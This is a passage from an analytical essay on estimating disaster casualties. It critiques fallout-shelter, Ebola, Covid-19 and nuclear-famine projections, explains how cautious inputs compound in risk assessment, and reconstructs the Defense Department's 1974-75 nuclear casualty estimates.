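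Brandt and Yoshimura's estimate of 3,600 casualties is too hopeful because it assumes that everybody follows the plan. They say that real compliance may be much lower. Suppose that nine in ten Chicagoans shelter as planned and one in ten, spread evenly over the area, stays outdoors. The casualties are then 0.9 × 3,600 + 0.1 × 100,000, or about 13,000, and about three quarters of them are people who stayed outdoors.

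The National Research Council concluded that nobody can convincingly predict to what extent people will be willing or able to stay indoors after a nuclear attack. In its calculations for an attack on an urban bunker, shelter spared between 100,000 and 600,000 people. That is a smaller proportion of the total than in Chicago, probably because the council also counted blast casualties, and fallout shelter gives much less protection against blast.

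It is harder to justify lowering an estimate for evacuation than for shelter, because evacuees have to travel through the hazard. In another of the Livermore scenarios, a person who shelters in a well-protected part of the US Capitol and walks out after an hour receives about 70 rem, most of it on the way. (One rem is about one rad here.) Waiting until the next day reduces the total to 17 rem. The dose also depends on the route. Someone who leaves after an hour receives about 45 rem going north and 78 rem going south, but nobody in the building would know which direction was safer.

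Sandia National Laboratories' *Analysis of sheltering and evacuation strategies for an urban nuclear detonation scenario*, which covers Los Angeles, finds that only a fairly small share of the population would gain much from even a well-informed evacuation. Similarly, Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Study Calls for Sheltering-in-Place in the Event of Nuclear Attack* reports that the details of organising evacuation, rescue and decontamination had very little effect on Wein, Choi and Denuit's casualty figures.

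*Determining optimal fallout shelter times following a nuclear detonation* notes that official guidance and earlier research disagree about when people in poor shelter should leave. In Chicago, moving to a better building helps most people only if they wait about an hour and then find one within minutes, which would be hard after a detonation.

The shelter may also not survive. According to FEMA, a ten-kiloton ground explosion would destroy most wooden houses between half a mile and a mile away. Fires could spread from there and drive people out of sound buildings while the radiation was still high, and those people would lose the benefit of a protection factor of 10.

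### The Ebola projection of September 2014

An analyst can calculate how much fallout radiation a wall blocks. Disease control is harder to model because people change their behaviour in response to the number of infections, which then affects how many more people are infected.

In September 2014, as Ebola was spreading through West Africa, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (2014). They projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 if trends continued without more intervention. They thought there were about 2.5 real cases for each reported one, which raised the total to 1.4 million, the figure that made the headlines.

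In another scenario in the same paper, about 70% of patients are in treatment units or other settings where they are unlikely to infect anybody by late December, and the epidemic is almost over by 20 January. The team also estimated that each 30-day delay in reaching 70% would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak.

By 18 January the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted about 19,000 cases in the two countries. The fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000, which is about 29 times the count. The 1.4 million estimate is 74 times the count, but it includes unreported cases, which the WHO count leaves out.

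Most of the gap comes from compounding. The CDC estimated the real total at about 21,000 cases by the end of September, so reaching 1.4 million by 20 January would take six doublings in sixteen weeks, or one every eighteen or nineteen days. Doubling every 30 days from the same starting point would have led to about 280,000 cases. In shorter projections, errors in the growth rate have less time to compound. *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (WHO Ebola Response Team, 2014) projected more than 20,000 cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone by 2 November if control measures didn't change, and the count on that date was about 13,000.

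The CDC's estimate of 1.4 million cases assumed no further intervention. Governments, aid agencies and local people then intervened on a large scale, so the outcome can't show that the estimate was wrong. The outcome is better compared with the 70% scenario, whose condition came closest to being met. That scenario was much more accurate. In the week to 18 January, Liberia reported eight confirmed cases and Sierra Leone 117.

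The 1.4 million is too high even as an estimate of what would have happened without foreign aid, because the model held behaviour constant for four months of a terrifying epidemic. Liberians changed how they buried the dead and cared for the sick, partly at the urging of health workers who were already there. Cases in Liberia began to fall in the autumn, before most of the foreign treatment units had opened. The *New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the eleven units the US military built there had treated a total of 28 Ebola patients.

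People can also give the projection too much credit for the response. President Obama announced the military mission on 16 September, a week before the CDC published the projection, though officials had probably seen the modelling by then. A projection can prompt action and still be too high, and the action doesn't show by how much.

### Imperial College's figures for Covid-19

The argument resumed on a larger scale in March 2020. On 16 March, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, which projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in an unmitigated epidemic.

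They assumed that each infected person infects 2.4 others at the start (the reproduction number) and that 0.9% of infected people die. With that reproduction number, the final-size equation gives 88% of the population infected. Their simulation, which placed people in households, schools and workplaces, gave 81%.

The team assumed the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", which made the estimated death toll higher. They also left out extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, which made it lower.

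The paper has two other sets of scenarios:

- Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it. The sick isolate, their households quarantine and the over-70s reduce their contacts. This halves the deaths, to about 250,000 in Britain and 1.1–1.2 million in the United States, even if every patient gets treatment. At the peak, patients would need at least eight times as many beds as hospitals could provide.
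- Suppression means measures strict enough to make the epidemic shrink, such as closing schools and reducing everybody's contacts. In the most favourable case Britain has about 5,600 deaths over two years, but the measures have to stay in force for most of that time, until a vaccine arrives.

By the spring of 2022 the United Kingdom had recorded more than 160,000 Covid-19 deaths and the United States about a million. The estimates of 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths were for an unmitigated epidemic, which neither country had, because both restricted public life within weeks and began vaccinating in December 2020. Critics have still treated the gap between the estimates and the recorded deaths as a failed prediction. The American toll was close to the mitigation estimate, but partly by coincidence, since vaccines and new variants changed the epidemic in ways that the March scenarios didn't cover.

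Sweden offers a fairer test of this kind of model, because its government didn't order a general lockdown. *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity* (Gardner, Willem and colleagues, 2020) used a similar model to project the effects of the country's existing policy. It projected a median of 96,000 deaths, and demand for intensive care in May at more than 40 times the usual capacity. Sweden broadly kept to that policy, so the projection can be judged as a forecast. The country recorded fewer than 10,000 deaths by the end of 2020, about a tenth of the projected median.

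One likely reason is that people protect themselves without orders. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile phone data to compare visits to American businesses on either side of boundaries between places with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. Hardly any population would therefore experience a strictly "unmitigated" epidemic. The unmitigated figure is still useful for showing what is at stake, but a government that wants to know what would happen if it did nothing needs a scenario in which the public responds anyway.

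### Five billion deaths from nuclear famine

The largest estimate in the literature on nuclear war depends more on mitigation than on anything else after the soot has risen. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve within two years of a war between the United States and Russia. In their scenario, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. That is more than twice as many warheads as in the National Academies' largest scenario, and the soot figure is subject to all the doubts about how much soot would rise that high.

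The team fed the cooling from a climate model into models of four major crops and of ocean fisheries. In the largest war, crop calories fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years. They then worked out how many people each country could keep alive on the food it had left, using data for 2010, when by their count the world had 6.7 billion people. About 5.3 billion, or 80%, would starve. That result depends on what the team assumed people would do:

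- International trade in food stops completely.
- Farmers divert half of the grain that livestock eat to people, and go on feeding the other half to animals.
- Farmers don't switch to hardier crops, move production to warmer places or build greenhouses, and nobody scales up unusual foods such as seaweed.
- Fuel, fertiliser and transport remain available.
- Each country gives some of its people just enough to survive, 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest get nothing.

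The first and third raise the toll, while the fourth lowers it. The last also lowers it, because the assumed rationing saves as many people as the food allows. If a country that can feed only a fifth of its people shared the food equally, everyone would starve. The team also left out damage to crops from extra ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination. The 5 billion is therefore not a bounding estimate, nor is it an unmitigated case, because it includes strict rationing and some diversion of animal feed.

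The same method gives 255 million deaths from starvation for the India-Pakistan war that produces 5 million tonnes of soot, although crop calories fall by only about 7%. If the world shared that loss evenly, most people would still have enough to eat. Much of the toll probably comes from the end of trade, which leaves importing countries with only what they grow.

### Adding trade and adaptation

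Hochman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a team that included Xia and Robock, put this smaller war into a model of the world economy in *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war*. In such a model, falling harvests raise prices, so farmers plant more and buyers switch to other foods. The food available worldwide fell by only a few per cent if trade kept working, but importers faced severe shortages if exporting countries kept their harvests for themselves.

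Food stocks also help, but only for a while, so an analyst who counts them in the first year has to remove them later. *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues, 2020) found that reserves and trade could largely absorb the loss in the first year. By the fifth year, supplies of maize and wheat were down by 13% worldwide, and by more than 20% in 71 countries with a combined 1.3 billion people.

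*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine in abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models a determined response to the largest war, which produces 150 million tonnes of soot. In the model, countries ration food, slaughter much of their livestock and stop turning crops into fuel. Farmers move hardy crops to where they can still grow. Industry builds greenhouses and seaweed farms, and makes sugar from wood and protein from natural gas. With these measures and continued trade, the world could produce enough food to prevent most of the famine. The paper shows that mass starvation isn't physically inevitable even after a war this large, but people might not manage the response it models.

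But a war on this scale might destroy the trade and industry that the response relies on. Greenhouses need plastic sheeting, for example, and making protein from gas requires working factories. The National Academies committee describes how damage could spread through supply chains, financial systems and communications well beyond the places that were hit. It also notes that sudden cooling, unlike gradual warming, would leave little time to adapt, so researchers can't estimate its effects simply by reversing the findings of warming studies.

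Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that if a loss of industry left farms without fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, yields of the main crops would fall by 35–48% once stocks ran out, even in normal sunlight. Governments also have a poor record of keeping trade open under much milder stress. In 2007 and 2008, when there was no global shortage of rice, exporters including India and Vietnam restricted sales, and the world price roughly tripled.

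The size of the war affects both how much people need to adapt and how much adaptation they can manage. After a regional war in South Asia, most of the world's ports, factories and grain exporters would be intact, so it's reasonable to assume that much trade would continue. After an exchange of thousands of warheads, two of the largest grain exporters would be in ruins. Xia's assumption of no trade is probably too pessimistic for the small war, and an assumption of full trade is probably too optimistic for the large one.

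Neither 5 billion deaths nor a world in which nearly everyone eats is a best estimate for the large war. An analyst who needs one number has to assign probabilities to different levels of surviving trade and industry, and there is very little evidence to base them on. The National Academies committee calls it a paradox that policy is most needed where uncertainty is greatest, in how people and governments would behave.

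### Mitigation that is too generous

An analyst who has just cut an estimate by 96% should be as suspicious of the cut as of the original figure. Several checks are quick to run:

- Take each response out in turn and recalculate. If the answer depends mostly on one of them, as it does on shelter in Chicago, that response needs the best evidence.
- Replace full compliance with what people did in past emergencies. Even the 99.5% evacuation in the reactor studies deserves this check.
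- Add a delay. For fallout, one hour more than triples the dose in a basement.
- Ask whether the event itself disables the response, as a fire does when it forces people out of a shelter.
- Check capacity. One patient benefits from a hospital bed, but a plan in which everybody falls ill in the same month can't give everybody that benefit.
- Ask how long people can keep it up. They need water and medicine after a day or two indoors, and they will go out to look for their children much sooner.
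- Check who gets the credit. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, estimated that government measures in eleven countries had averted about 3.1 million deaths by early May. Their model attributed the fall in transmission to those measures, so it also credited governments with whatever people would have done on their own.

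Averages can hide a failure of mitigation even when each input is realistic. If a planner assumes that everyone in the fallout example reaches a basement with a protection factor of 10 by hour 1, everyone receives 71 roentgens and almost nobody dies. If instead 60% manage this, 15% arrive an hour late and 25% stay in wooden houses with a factor of 3, the average dose is about 138 roentgens. Livermore's figures give less than a 5% chance of death at that level. But the 40% who were late or badly sheltered receive about 240 roentgens each, and interpolating between those figures suggests that 6–9% of the whole group would die without treatment.

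## Combining cautious inputs without multiplying the caution

Suppose an analyst chooses a cautious value for each of five factors in the chain, one that the truth has only a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding. If she multiplies the five values, the chance that the true harm exceeds her result is roughly 1 in 8,500, far lower than 1 in 20, because several factors would have to be unusually high together, or one extraordinarily high.

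### How the caution multiplies

A quantity has a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile and a 50% chance of exceeding its median. Many inputs are uncertain by a factor, so that three times the median is about as likely as a third of it. Analysts often describe such an input with a lognormal distribution, in which the input's natural logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, s, measures the spread. The 95th percentile of a normal curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so if s is 0.7, the input's 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × 0.7) times its median, or about 3.2 times.

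Suppose an analyst sets each of n inputs at its 95th percentile. The inputs have the same spread and are independent, meaning that knowing the value of one doesn't help her predict the others.

1. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms. Each logarithm is 1.645 × s above its median, so the sum is 1.645 × s × n above its own.
2. The spread of the sum grows only to s × √n, because high and low values partly cancel.
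3. Dividing the first number by the second puts the product 1.645 × √n standard deviations above the centre, so:

percentile of the product = Φ(1.645√n)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below a point x standard deviations above its centre, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. For five inputs, 1.645 × √5 is 3.68 and Φ(3.68) is about 0.9999, so the product is near the 99.99th percentile.

With s = 0.7, the analyst's product is about 317 times the median harm. The true 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × 0.7 × √5), or about 13 times the median, and the mean (the probability-weighted average) is e^(5 × 0.7² ÷ 2), or about 3.4 times the median. Her figure is about 24 times the 95th percentile she wanted and 93 times the mean.

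| Inputs at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the truth is higher | Product ÷ true 95th percentile (s = 0.7) | Product ÷ mean (s = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 4.3 | 15 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 24 | 93 |

Critics of cautious estimates sometimes exaggerate this effect. In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, Finkel (1989) criticizes a shortcut in a draft by the consultancy Environ. The shortcut raises 0.05 to the fifth power and concludes that the estimate has a 1-in-3-million chance of being too low. That is the chance that all five inputs are too low, but the estimate can also be too low when one input is far too low and the other four are not.

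### Reading the percentile from the result

The remedy is to apply the caution once, at the end. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from that input's distribution, multiplies the values and records the answer. After 10,000 rounds, the analyst sorts the answers from lowest to highest and uses the 9,500th as her estimate of the 95th percentile. Poulter links the method's growing popularity to dissatisfaction with calculations that use a single figure for each input.

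An analyst who has no time for a simulation can use a lower percentile for each input if the inputs are about equally uncertain. Multiplying five such inputs at their 77th percentiles gives a product at about its 95th percentile.

Simulation doesn't always lower an estimate. It can also show that the answer might be much higher than a calculation from best estimates suggests. In 1987 the EPA cut its figure for the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. It used a model of how mice and people process the chemical, with a best estimate for each of its 46 parameters. According to Finkel, two government scientists gave each parameter a plausible range and ran the model 1,000 times. The 50th-highest result, which estimates the 95th percentile, was above the EPA's original figure and more than ten times the revised one.

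### When the effect is large and when it is slight

The formula assumes that the inputs are independent and have equal spreads, but real inputs often meet neither condition. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows that the amount of compounding depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen for them. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two ways to measure this. One is the percentile that the product reaches. The other is the ratio, 24 in the example above, of the product to the true value at the intended percentile. Cullen applied both to five published simulations and found dramatic compounding in some cases and much less in others.

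An estimate's percentile can make it look far too cautious even when its ratio to the true 95th percentile is small. If the five inputs each have a spread of only 0.1, for example, their product is still near the 99.99th percentile but is just 1.6 times the true 95th. The ratio matters more for most purposes, because a factor of 1.6 would not change the design of a town's defences.

Compounding also matters less when one input is much more uncertain than the rest. In an example from an EPA staff paper (2004), a pollutant's concentration varies a thousandfold, while lifespans and breathing rates vary by about 25% either way. If four other inputs vary as little as that and those ranges cover 95% of cases, setting all five inputs at their 95th percentiles puts the product at about its 98th percentile, which is roughly twice its true 95th-percentile value. Setting only the concentration at its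 95th percentile and the others at their means gives almost exactly the 95th percentile of the product.

Correlation between the inputs matters as much. If the inputs rise and fall together perfectly, the product of their 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the product, so the caution does not compound. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair of inputs cuts the overstatement from a factor of 24 to under 4. Fuel load and smoke height in a burning city are positively correlated. Errors can also be correlated. Finkel points out that an analyst who overlooks a route of exposure may underestimate both the concentration people encounter and the number of people exposed.

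A simulation that ignores correlations between inputs can therefore produce an estimate that is too low. If the five inputs move together perfectly but the simulation draws them independently, its 95th percentile is 24 times too low. The EPA requires analysts who submit simulations to discuss and account for moderate and strong correlations.

The best-known complaint about compounding concerns Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, start from two EPA decisions. The agency had set the range of cancer risk that could remain after a clean-up, and it had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above the goal. Those decisions already contained the caution the agency wanted. The EPA then told assessors in its guidance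 to use methods and exposure values whose caution compounded, so a site had to be much cleaner than the goal required before an assessment would show that it met the goal.

The EPA's staff paper replies that Superfund assessments use an average for the concentration, usually the most variable input, and high values for only some of the others. (The average is itself an upper confidence limit, which adds considerable caution when there are few samples.) This mix of average and high values would keep the result reasonable at many sites. But the staff paper also concedes that without a detailed uncertainty analysis nobody can tell where in the plausible range an estimate lies, so its assurance that the estimates aren't exaggerated is hard to accept as a general rule.

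### The defence of caution

Some people want estimates to err on the high side. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a 1994 National Academies report, compares a regulator to a traveller who would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late. She doesn't want a best estimate of the journey time, because being late is much worse than being early. One committee member wrote the appendix on behalf of colleagues who shared this view, and the full committee did not endorse it. Finkel was on that committee, so his article and the appendix aren't fully independent.

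Finkel calculates that choosing the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, because the estimate has a 5% chance of being too low and a 95% chance of being too high. Choosing the median is also a value judgement, because it treats the two errors as equally bad. A similar rule applies to deciding whether to act at all. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes Talbot Page's 1978 argument that regulators should weigh the harm of missing a real danger against the harm of a false alarm, each multiplied by its probability. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, they should act whenever the chance of danger is above 5%.

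This is a good argument for a cautious result, but it doesn't justify compounding caution across the inputs. A regulator who thinks underestimates are 19 times as bad as overestimates should use the 95th percentile of the harm. The product of five 95th percentiles implies a ratio of about 8,500 to one, which nobody chose.

Caution in some inputs can also make up for others that are too low or missing. Finkel has several examples:

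- For vinyl chloride, a liver carcinogen, a straight line drawn from tests at high doses gave a potency nine times lower than one drawn from tests at low doses. An enzyme that turns the chemical into its harmful form can't keep up at high doses.
- At a smelter in Tacoma, the EPA cut its estimate of arsenic from the chimneys about fourfold, but found that it had underestimated leaks from valves and other equipment by about half. The leaks were closer to the ground, where people breathe, so the two corrections roughly balanced.
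- Standard assessments treated everyone as equally susceptible to carcinogens, although a preliminary study suggested that one person in twenty might be about 25 times as susceptible as the average.

An analyst who corrects only the inputs that are too high may therefore move the total further from the truth. Finkel admits that it is unsatisfying to reach the right answer through errors that happen to cancel. It is also unreliable, because the overestimate in one input may be larger or smaller than the underestimate in another. If the analyst can identify a missing factor, she should estimate it, even if only roughly.

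Another argument is that best estimates can be unstable. In one comparison of two animal studies that differed by a single tumour, the best estimates of cancer risk differed by a factor of 174, while the upper limits differed by only 25%. In *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991), Belzer, an economist at the White House budget office, argued that the usual model gives steady answers because it is insensitive to the data. Both points are fair. A figure that barely changes is convenient for writing rules, but for the same reason it is little help in judging whether one chemical is more dangerous than another.

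### When the mean is higher than the 95th percentile

Part of the defence concerns very skewed distributions, in which a small chance of an enormous toll pulls up the mean. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median and the 95th percentile is e^(1.645σ) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the result's natural logarithm. The mean therefore exceeds the 95th percentile once σ is above 2 × 1.645, or about 3.3. A regulator who uses the 95th percentile for such a risk may think she is being cautious, but her figure is below the expected harm.

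The mean can also exceed the 95th percentile when the distribution isn't lognormal. The EPA's staff paper gives an example of 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 and the mean is 19.47 (misprinted in the paper as 1.947).

This problem can occur, but few estimates are skewed enough to cause it. A total spread (σ) of 3.3 puts the 95th percentile at more than 200 times the median. In the worked example, σ is about 1.6 and the mean is only a quarter of the 95th percentile.

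The National Academies appendix also claims that skewness seriously undermines the complaint about compounding. If every input's 95th percentile is below its mean, each further input makes the product less cautious. This is correct, but an input's 95th percentile is below its mean only if its spread is above 3.3. Suppose five inputs each have a spread of 2, which is already very uncertain. The mean of the result is 14 times its true 95th percentile, as the appendix warns, but the product of the five 95th percentiles is still more than 600 times the mean. In such cases, the analyst should calculate the mean and the 95th percentile from the same simulation and report both.

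### Uneven caution

Finkel defends cautious estimates, but he takes seriously the objection that some rules add more caution to some estimates than to others. He credits the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser with the term for this, "asymmetric conservatism." Under one such rule, assessors assume that the most exposed person lives at the fence of a waste site, in the path of the pollution. At one site somebody does, while at another the nearest house is hundreds of yards away in a different direction. The first estimate might have a 1-in-10 chance of being too low and the second a 1-in-1,000 chance, but the estimates don't show this difference. A regulator who compares them may therefore spend money on the smaller risk.

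Compounding produces the same distortion even if every analyst follows the same rule, because some estimates have more uncertain inputs than others. Suppose a chemical store has a median toll of 100 deaths, calculated by multiplying five uncertain inputs, and a dam has a median toll of 1,000 deaths, which depends on only one uncertain input. Every input has a spread of 0.7.

| Figure | Chemical store | Dam |
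|---|---|---|
| Every uncertain input at its 95th percentile | 31,700 | 3,200 |
| True 95th percentile | 1,300 | 3,200 |
| Mean | 340 | 1,280 |

The store appears ten times as deadly as the dam when the inputs are cautious, but about a quarter as deadly when the two are compared by their mean estimates. Each extra step with a cautious input makes a hazard seem more dangerous, so analysts who work in more detail are penalised.

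Cautious rules can also discourage research. Finkel notes that if an agency always uses the animal test that gives the highest risk estimate, a company has almost no reason to pay for another test. Belzer argues that such biases combine to overstate risks by orders of magnitude and put the government's priorities in the wrong order. The EPA's staff paper cites the National Research Council, which in 1994 found little evidence that the agency's estimates were much higher than reasonably prudent ones, such as the 95th or 99th percentile. Belzer's figure isn't a measurement of how far typical estimates exceed the truth, and neither is the council's finding, which compares estimates with cautious benchmarks. But the objection about priorities doesn't depend on the average excess, because even modest caution can reverse a ranking if it is uneven.

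*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a guide for the British nuclear industry, calls over-conservatism "relatively common" and suggests comparing facilities to spot it. If one facility's assessment finds many shortfalls while a similar or more hazardous facility has passed a valid assessment with hardly any, the difference may lie in the assumptions.

### Why the top of a list is probably too high

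Ranking hazards by estimated death toll also tends to exaggerate the top one, even when nobody is deliberately cautious. Suppose that ten hazards would each kill exactly 1,000 people, and that analysts estimate each toll with an independent error, equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural-log units. The hazard with the largest upward error will rank first, typically with an estimate of about 2,850. With a hundred hazards, the top estimate is typically about 5,600.

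In real lists the true tolls differ, so a hazard can also rank first because it really is the worst. But between two hazards of similar size, the one with the larger upward error ranks higher, and large errors are more likely for poorly understood hazards. The top-ranked hazard is therefore more likely to have been overestimated than one picked at random. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. Careful bidders at auctions allow for it by offering less than they think an item is worth, since the winner is often the person who overvalued it most.

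To correct the estimates, analysts should pull each one towards the typical value for hazards of its kind, and pull the most uncertain ones furthest. If true tolls are lognormal and vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway to the typical value on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 100 times the typical toll becomes 10 times. The top hazard then needs no extra reduction for ranking highest. This method requires knowing how much true tolls vary, which analysts can find out for chemical leaks but not for events that have never happened.

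### Could the top existential risk be 50,000 times too high?

Existential risks are threats that could destroy humanity. The claim that the highest-ranked one could be overestimated by a factor of 50,000 or more is based on a simple simulation of 100 threats. Each has a true probability of at least one in ten million, and the number of threats falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in probability. The simulation multiplies each probability by a random lognormal error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about a third of the estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 100. The highest estimate is too high by a median factor of about 60,000.

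Nearly all of that number comes from the assumed error. If the 100 threats were equally dangerous, the top-ranked one would be overestimated by the largest of 100 random errors, typically a factor of about 84,000. The simulated threats mostly differ in actual danger by less than a factor of 100, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the errors.

To see how much this matters, replace the true probabilities with a lognormal distribution and vary the two spreads. (The calculation ignores the rule that no probability can exceed 100%.)

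| Standard deviation of the true risks | Standard deviation of the errors | Typical overestimate of the top threat among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None, all equal | 2 orders of magnitude | 84,000 times |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 2 orders of magnitude | 3,000 times |
| None, all equal | 1 order of magnitude | 290 times |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 1 order of magnitude | 13 times |

We don't have data to show which row is closest to reality. The assumed error is based on how widely forecasters disagree, which is an imperfect guide to error. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of that disagreement, which would make the published figure more accurate than a typical individual forecast. But mistakes that all the forecasters share don't show up as disagreement, so the error could be larger than assumed. The number of threats is also a guess, and using 10 instead of 100 lowers the simulation's overestimate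 to about 1,000.

The simulation usually ranks a different threat first each time it runs, whereas actual lists from different groups tend to have the same few threats at the top. This mismatch would be good evidence against the model if the groups worked independently, but many of them read and influence one another.

The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size. In another version, half of the threats have errors of one order of magnitude and half have errors of two. The top threat in the uncertain half typically appears 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the better-understood half, but is really about a quarter as dangerous. An analyst comparing a speculative threat with a well-studied one should therefore discount the speculative one more heavily. She could justify dividing it by 50,000 only if she knew that true risks hardly differ, which nobody knows.

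## Checking the finished estimate in both directions

Dividing an estimate by a discount factor corrects the total without showing which input was wrong. A reviewer with time to open the estimate up can usually do better, and should expect to find some inputs that are too low. A sensible order is:

1. Rebuild the chain by writing out every factor and multiplying again. The estimate fails if its published inputs don't give its published total, or if the reviewer has to guess an input to get there.
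2. Label each input as measured, assumed or bounding. A bad sign is an old assumption that people now cite as if somebody had measured it.
3. Compare the total with physical ceilings, such as the number of people within range. More deaths than people is an obvious failure. A rough calculation can also serve as a floor, and a total far below it needs explaining.
4. Run the method on a past event. It fails if it misses the known result by much more than its stated uncertainty, as forecasts of high-rising smoke did in Kuwait.
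5. Vary one input at a time, then several together. The estimate is weak if it moves severalfold with an input that nobody has defended.
6. Get a second model from people who didn't build the first. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the reviewer should check that they don't simply share the same data.
7. List what the estimate leaves out and the direction of each omission. If there is no list, or every item on it pushes the same way, the total is probably off.

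These checks work equally well on low estimates. In 1974 the US Defense Department gave Congress estimates that were too low and failed several of the checks.

### How the Defense Department's estimate grew

That year Defense Secretary James Schlesinger argued that the United States should be able to respond to a limited nuclear attack on military targets that caused "relatively few civilian casualties". At a Senate hearing in March, he said he meant 15,000 to 25,000. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) reports that he never explained where those numbers came from.

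In September he returned with calculations and put the total at about a million deaths. Duffield and von Hippel (1984), in *The Short-term Consequences of Nuclear War for Civilians*, set out the parts:

- 800,000 deaths from an attack on the missile silos, with one 1-megaton warhead exploding in the air over each, August winds, and everyone downwind staying in the best available underground shelter for about two weeks;
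- 300,000 from one such warhead high above each of 46 bomber and tanker bases;
- 250,000 from attacks on four naval bases.

The parts add up to 1.35 million, so even the first check finds a small discrepancy.

The senators asked for an outside review. The reviewers pointed out that the assumed attacks "were evidently not designed to maximize destruction" of the missiles and bombers. They asked the department to add ground-level explosions, which destroy silos more effectively but produce far more fallout. They also wanted several warheads around each bomber base, a range of winds, and less optimistic assumptions about shelter.

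In July 1975 the department reported 3.2 to 16.3 million deaths. The estimate for an attack on the silos alone rose from 800,000 deaths to more than 5 million with two 550-kiloton warheads on each silo, and to 18 million with 3-megaton warheads. The 16.3 million figure was about 650 times the highest Schlesinger had given sixteen months earlier, though nobody knows what attack he had in mind.

### Finding the inputs that nobody stated

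The department had published too little for anyone to repeat its bomber-base calculation directly. It said the warheads exploded at an "optimum" height but did not say what that was, so Duffield and von Hippel worked backwards to find it.

They began with the number of people at each distance from the 46 bases, about six million of them within ten miles. For the death rate, they used a survey of Hiroshima and related deaths to overpressure, the amount by which a blast wave raises the air pressure. With p as the overpressure in pounds per square inch, their curve is:

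share killed = exp(−0.69 × (7.4 ÷ p)^1.4)

Half of the people die at a blast pressure of 7.4 pounds per square inch, about 9% at 3 and 0.2% at 1.5. Trying different heights showed that the total came to 300,000 if the warheads exploded about 5 kilometres up. An attacker who wanted to wreck as many aircraft as possible would have chosen about 3 kilometres, and the same calculation gives a million deaths at that height. The department had apparently assumed that the attacker would give up some military effect, which spared civilians. That could happen, but readers of the 300,000 estimate had no way of seeing that the department had chosen this assumption.

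The second step, labelling, exposes a different problem. Official American estimates had long assumed that half the people who receive 450 rads of radiation die without intensive treatment. Nobody had measured this, and Daugherty and colleagues explain that 450 was near the top of the range scientists considered possible. A 1960 estimate based on Marshall Islanders exposed to fallout and on experiments with dogs was 350 rads, and a later one based on Hiroshima was 220. Using 450 assumes that people can survive more radiation, which lowers the estimated death toll.

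The estimate's shelter assumption needs a label too. Some analysts credited improvised shelters with protection factors above 100, which is unrealistic for a whole population over several weeks. Even people who spend two days behind a perfect shield and then go outside for two hours a day have an effective factor of only about 20.

For an estimate that fails the comparison with a floor, Duffield and von Hippel turn to war games about Germany. Paul Bracken, a researcher who studied them, reported that they predicted thousands of civilian deaths from battlefield nuclear weapons. The programs assumed that there were no refugees on the roads and that Soviet troops would advance into unpopulated areas. A rough calculation gives a very different answer. The smallest suitable warhead would expose about 5 square kilometres to potentially lethal radiation, the two Germanies had 200 people per square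 kilometre, and stopping a large tank attack would take more than a thousand warheads:

5 × 200 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 people

Some people would be indoors and some of the areas would overlap, so the figure isn't a strict minimum. But it is still hundreds of times higher than a result in the thousands, and the difference came from a few lines of code that kept the armies away from the towns.

### Two models that both fit Hiroshima

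The overpressure curve easily passes a test against Hiroshima because Duffield and von Hippel fitted it to Hiroshima. They then fitted a second curve to the same deaths, this time attributing all of them to heat, and it passes just as well.
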